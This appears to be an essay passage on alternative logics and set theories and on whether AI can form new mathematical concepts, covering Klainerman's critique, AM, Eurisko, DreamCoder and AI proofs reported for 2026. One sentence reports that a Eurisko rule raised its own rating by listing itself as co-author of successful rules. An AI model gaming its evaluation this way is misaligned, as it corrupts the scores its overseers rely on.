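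In the 1970s, the logician Robert Meyer combined Peano's axioms with a relevant logic, which requires a premise to have some bearing on the conclusion. Using a small finite model, he proved that this system doesn't prove 0 = 1. His proof is elementary, whereas by Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove the same about itself. But in 1992, Meyer and Harvey Friedman showed that his system can't prove some theorems of ordinary Peano arithmetic.

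### Proofs that contain programs

Constructive logic grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's early twentieth-century criticism of classical mathematics. It drops the law that every statement is either true or false. A constructive proof that something exists must show how to find it.

An irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. A classical proof of this starts with √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which provides an example. The proof doesn't establish which case holds. A constructive proof could use √2 to the power log₂ 9, which is 3.

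Constructive proofs contain methods that a computer can run. In type theory, which Per Martin-Löf developed from the 1970s on, a statement corresponds to a type of data, and a proof is a program that produces data of that type. Lean works this way and offers classical laws as extra axioms. This helps an AI that has to write correct programs, but it does not expand what computers can compute.

It doesn't remove incompleteness either. In 1933 Gödel, and independently Gerhard Gentzen, found a translation from classical Peano arithmetic into its constructive counterpart, Heyting arithmetic. It replaces

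$$A \lor B \;\text{ by }\; \neg(\neg A \land \neg B), \qquad \exists x\,A \;\text{ by }\; \neg\forall x\,\neg A,$$

and leaves the rest of arithmetic essentially as it was. Peano arithmetic proves a statement exactly when Heyting arithmetic proves the translation. Either both systems are consistent or neither is, and Gödel's theorems apply to both. The two systems even prove the same programs to halt on every input.

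The diagonal argument also limits type theories in which every program halts. Suppose such a theory contained an interpreter for all its own programs from numbers to numbers. Then it would also contain a program that runs program n on input n and adds 1. This program's output on input n would differ from program n's, so it would differ from every program in the theory, including itself, which is impossible. A language in which every program halts therefore can't contain its own interpreter. Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 that the first version of Martin-Löf's type theory was inconsistent because it included a type of all types.

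Cantor proved that, in classical mathematics, no list contains all the real numbers. In 2024 Andrej Bauer and James Hanson constructed a mathematical universe, governed by constructive logic, in which such a list exists. The usual proof that there is no such list needs a way to choose decimal digits for each real number, and their universe has none. Even there, no list contains all infinite sequences of whole numbers, because the diagonal argument for them is constructive. Bauer and Hanson built this universe within classical mathematics, and it gives a computer no new abilities.

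### Sets that contain themselves, and mathematics without members

ZFC forbids a set from being a member of itself. Peter Aczel's 1988 book on non-well-founded sets replaces that rule with an axiom about diagrams. Draw dots for sets and arrows from each set to its members. By Aczel's axiom, every such diagram describes exactly one set for each dot. A single dot with an arrow to itself describes a set Ω whose only member is Ω:

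$$\Omega = \{\Omega\}.$$

Aczel's set theory is convenient for describing things that refer to themselves, such as a database with an entry for itself or two people who each know what the other knows. But one can build its sets out of diagrams inside ZFC, so the theory is consistent if ZFC is. Russell's argument also still applies, so there is no set of all sets that aren't members of themselves.

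W. V. Quine's New Foundations of 1937 goes further by allowing a set of all sets. It avoids Russell's paradox by restricting the formulas that can define a set. Ernst Specker proved in 1953 that this theory contradicts the axiom of choice, and for decades nobody knew whether it was consistent. Randall Holmes found a proof that it is, and Sky Wilshaw finished checking the proof in 2024 using Lean, a program based on type theory.

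Category theory describes mathematical objects through the maps, or arrows, between them rather than through their members. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in 1945, and in 1964 Lawvere used it to axiomatize sets without taking membership as basic. His axioms are somewhat weaker than ZFC, but with one further axiom, theorems of either system can be translated into the other. Computers can check proofs in either system.

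Category theory may be a richer language for evolution, as Kauffman and Roli's reviewer suggests, since arrows might describe how an old part takes on a new function more naturally than a list of members would. But someone still has to specify the arrows, and can't draw one from a screwdriver to a paint can before thinking of using the screwdriver to open the can. The diagonal argument also still applies, because Lawvere proved his fixed-point theorem for a general class of categories that includes the category of sets.

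## Whether machines can form new concepts

People devised all the alternative logics and set theories described so far. If self-improvement needs new mathematics, an AI might be able to devise that too, and the need would then delay a singularity without preventing it. The AI would have to form new concepts as well as prove theorems about existing ones.

### What is the gradient to general relativity?

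Training an AI means adjusting it to reduce a loss function, a number that measures how badly it performs a task. The gradient shows which small adjustments reduce that number fastest. In the essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that this process can produce unexpected abilities, but only within a space of possibilities that someone has defined. He asks what the loss function would be for discovering algebra or quantum mechanics, and what gradient leads from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He doesn't claim to have proved that none exists, but he thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion should answer these questions.

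The history of Mercury's orbit shows how hard his question is. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that the orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, so they had an error to reduce, but nothing about the error suggested curved spacetime. The obvious explanation was another planet, since Urbain Le Verrier had predicted Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers looked for it in vain for decades. Einstein started from a different fact, that all bodies fall at the same rate, and used Mercury's orbit in 1915 to test his theory.

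Klainerman's main mathematical example is the equation of degree five. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves all such equations. A few years later, Évariste Galois explained why by studying the ways to rearrange an equation's solutions that keep every algebraic relation between them true. For x² − 2 = 0, one can swap √2 and −√2. These rearrangements form what Galois called a group, and the group's structure determines whether arithmetic and roots are enough to solve the equation. They are enough for x⁵ − 2 = 0 but not for x⁵ − x − 1 = 0.

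Abel had already settled the famous question, so a system rewarded only for settling it would have received no further reward for inventing groups. Yet mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, as Klainerman notes, while groups are now fundamental throughout mathematics and science. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes something similar in his own work. The hard part, he writes, was sensing that a certain kind of theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. After that, he knew the proof would be straightforward.

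Klainerman also argues that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced the ideas. This is a weaker point, because students learn from the same texts and some of them still have new ideas. Some AI systems also learn from their own failed and successful attempts, as he acknowledges. He adds that the human mind looks for a way out whenever it notices that it is confined, and he compares the mind, only as a metaphor, to a set that contains itself. ZFC forbids such sets, but Aczel's set theory allows them, and a computer can work with that theory.

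Jacob Tsimerman, who in July 2026 won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made the opposite prediction. According to *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026), a report from that month's International Congress of Mathematicians, he ended his lecture by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to propose conjectures and "insightful definitions" as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such confidence irresponsible, partly because it demoralizes young mathematicians. He also objects to Tsimerman's description of mathematics as a closed system, arguing that it looks closed only to people who think its purpose is to settle well-known problems in established fields.

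### AM and Eurisko

Programs have been inventing definitions for fifty years. In 1976 Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. AM was not given a specific problem to solve. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or changing its definition, and always worked on the one its rules rated most interesting.

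AM had a rule for making a definition less strict if it had too few examples. Random pairs of lists are rarely equal, so AM weakened the definition of equality and arrived at the concept of lists having the same length. From there it reached whole numbers, addition, multiplication and divisors. AM also had a rule for examining extreme cases, so it looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and it also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, but it couldn't prove anything.

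Lenat's program AM defined the concept of a number with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12 or 24. Lenat at first thought the concept was new, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers in 1915.

AM then produced less and less of interest. Lenat attributed this to its rules, which suited sets better than the number theory it had moved on to, and to its inability to write new ones. His next program, Eurisko, treated its rules as concepts, so it could modify them too. Its best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of ships within a budget. Lenat won the American championship with Eurisko's help in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organizers changed the game's rules. He estimated his own share of the credit at about 60%. Eurisko had trouble evaluating its own rules. One rule gained a high rating by listing itself as a co-author of other rules that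 had done well.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a detailed critique of AM. They found that Lenat's thesis described a simpler and more uniform program than the one he had run, and that the published rules did not fully account for some of the important discoveries. Other researchers couldn't easily check, because Lenat had not published the code. So it's hard to know how much Lenat had built AM's discoveries into the program, perhaps without meaning to.

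In the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM had succeeded. AM wrote its definitions as short programs in Lisp, a programming language designed for handling lists. In Lisp, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first members are equal and the remaining lists are equal too. Deleting the condition about first members turns this into a definition of lists with the same length. This crude edit produced an important concept because many mathematical ideas differ only slightly when written in Lisp. As AM's definitions grew longer, such edits mostly produced nonsense. This supports Klainerman's point about prescribed spaces, except that Lisp can express any computable idea. AM's space did contain better concepts, but its method for finding them no longer worked.

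Later programs had similar successes and limitations. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR defined "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 9 has three divisors, and 3 divides 9. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. The concept is respectable, but it didn't reorganize number theory.

### A loss function for concepts

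Part of Klainerman's question does have an answer. One can score a set of definitions D by how much it shortens the solutions to a list of problems:

$$\text{loss}(D) = \text{length}(D) + \sum_i \text{length of the shortest solution to problem } i \text{ using } D.$$

Suppose 50 proofs each contain a slightly different version of the same 200-line argument, 10,000 lines in all. If a new definition and a general theorem about it take 300 lines, and each proof then needs only 5 lines to apply the theorem, the total falls to 550. A new concept improves this score only if it saves more lines than it adds.

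Kevin Ellis and colleagues used a score of this kind in DreamCoder, a program they published in 2021. It solves small programming tasks, finds patterns that its solutions share, and adds them to its language as new functions. This expands its set of concepts while the loss function stays fixed. It then trains a neural network to solve further tasks with the larger language. In one experiment, it started with basic operations on numbers and lists, built up the operations of vector algebra, and used them to express laws of physics.

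However, the score depends on the list of problems. Galois's groups would score well on a list with enough equations, but nobody in 1830 could have listed the problems about crystals and elementary particles that physicists later used groups to solve. A system of this kind also needs a person or procedure to supply new problems. Klainerman expects many of them to come from physics, which has often led mathematicians to questions they wouldn't otherwise have asked.

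### What AI proved in 2026

AI is now very good at solving existing problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a single year.

Counterexamples, which can come from a clever search without any general idea, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the past decade. The share was about the same in OpenAI's release of 6 October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, of which 78, or 21%, were counterexamples.

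These counts are strong evidence about AI's ability to prove theorems but weak evidence about its ability to form concepts, because the concepts in an open problem's statement exist before the AI starts. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes Tao as saying that AI succeeds by using mature theories and textbooks. One has to examine the solutions themselves to find out whether they contain new concepts. Klainerman distinguishes between proofs that rely on a new concept, a powerful extension of known methods, or a computation too large for people.

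OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, seems to rely least on a new concept. It constructs a flow that breaks down under a specially designed external force. Klainerman, who works on equations of this kind, finds the solution technically impressive but says it teaches us little about real fluids.

Two of the October proofs clearly extend known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems. It replaces a curved space with a more complicated object made of layers. OpenAI's model used the trick to solve two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart. He calls the solutions "deeply creative", and he evidently had not thought of using his own trick there.

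The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. It descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, about the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. The core of Stepanov's argument is a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 1)² is zero twice at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then

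$$mN \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le D/m.$$

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so the argument had been hard to transfer to the original hypothesis. Alpöge found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. Claude then proposed imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", an established way to carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. For a sum over the numbers up to a million, the chain has about a thousand links.

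This is a new use of an old technique. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He also recalls Tao's prediction in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second may be close to what happened.

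The proof looks like a powerful extension of known methods, but it is too early to be sure. Galois also built on earlier work, particularly Joseph-Louis Lagrange's study of the effects of rearranging an equation's solutions. Galois died in 1832, and his main papers did not appear in print until 1846. A reader who judged them in their first few weeks might well have called them an extension of Lagrange's work. If other mathematicians or AIs use chains of theta lifts to prove results unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, people may come to regard these chains as a new concept.

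### Proofs without understanding

Mathematicians normally need years to find the reusable ideas in a proof, and they have only started on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the day after its release, before a complete human-readable version existed. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has been writing such a version with the help of AI, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

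The process is further along for a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose AI proof human experts have unpacked. One mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called the implications "staggering", but a theorem can have enormous implications even if its proof contains no new concept.

In September, 25 Fields medallists warned that AI companies were losing sight of conceptual understanding, which they consider the real goal of mathematics. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, treats solving problems as only a proxy for that goal. The proxy used to work well because a solution to a famous problem nearly always came with new insights. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts will break this connection. They don't deny that AI can have ideas,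 since they speak of "AI-conceived ideas", but they say that such ideas never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them and connect them with the rest of mathematics.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, and no single mathematician can fully absorb it. The medallists have a strong case about what mathematics is for. Self-improvement raises a different question, because a machine could use a concept to build a better machine even if no person ever understood it.

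### The foundations under these proofs

None of this required a new foundation for mathematics, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat different objects as equal when they are equivalent in a chosen respect, as 1/2 and 2/4 are. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, and together with the others it implies that every statement is either true or false. The proof therefore uses classical logic. Carneiro's result shows that Lean's foundations are only somewhat stronger than ZFC.

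It could have turned out differently. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an elementary statement about every whole number n from 1 upwards:

$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n.$$

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.83. A program can check any given n, so the hypothesis is a Π₁ sentence, like Goldbach's conjecture. If it were false, a long enough calculation would refute it. So if ZFC could neither prove nor refute it, it would be true, and a machine would need stronger axioms to prove it.

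If ZFC is consistent, it cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. To settle it, a machine would have to propose a new axiom and give reasons for accepting it. Training with a proof checker does not reward this, because a new axiom counts as a fault. Rubinstein scanned all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof for unproved assumptions, and any axiom that Claude had added would have counted against the proof. This is the right policy for checking a proof, but it means that the successes of 2026 are almost no evidence of whether AI could propose a new axiom and defend it against critics, as Zermelo did with the axiom of choice.

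### What would count as a new framework

A new definition in a proof doesn't show that a machine has formed a new concept, since AI-written Lean files are full of definitions that nobody will use again. A shorter proof doesn't show it either. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. Removing repetition can shorten a proof a great deal without any new concept.

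Better evidence would be a definition that an AI introduced for one purpose but that also made unrelated problems easier, as the concept of a group did. Researchers could measure this by removing the definition from the AI's library and checking how many other proofs became much longer or disappeared. They would also have to search the earlier literature, since AM and HR both reinvented known concepts. The evidence would be most convincing if it included questions that nobody could have stated without the definition.

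Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would answer Klainerman directly, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving texts from before 1911 amount to a small fraction of what today's models learn from, and the model might simply be too weak.

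For self-improvement, the most relevant concepts are those of AI research. Klainerman expects people to remain the source of the new ideas and fundamental design changes that AI needs. OpenAI's researchers already credit Codex with helping produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, but an insight can be important without changing the framework. An AI would clearly prove Klainerman wrong if it replaced the transformer with a design that no person had suggested, and later models kept using that design because it worked better.
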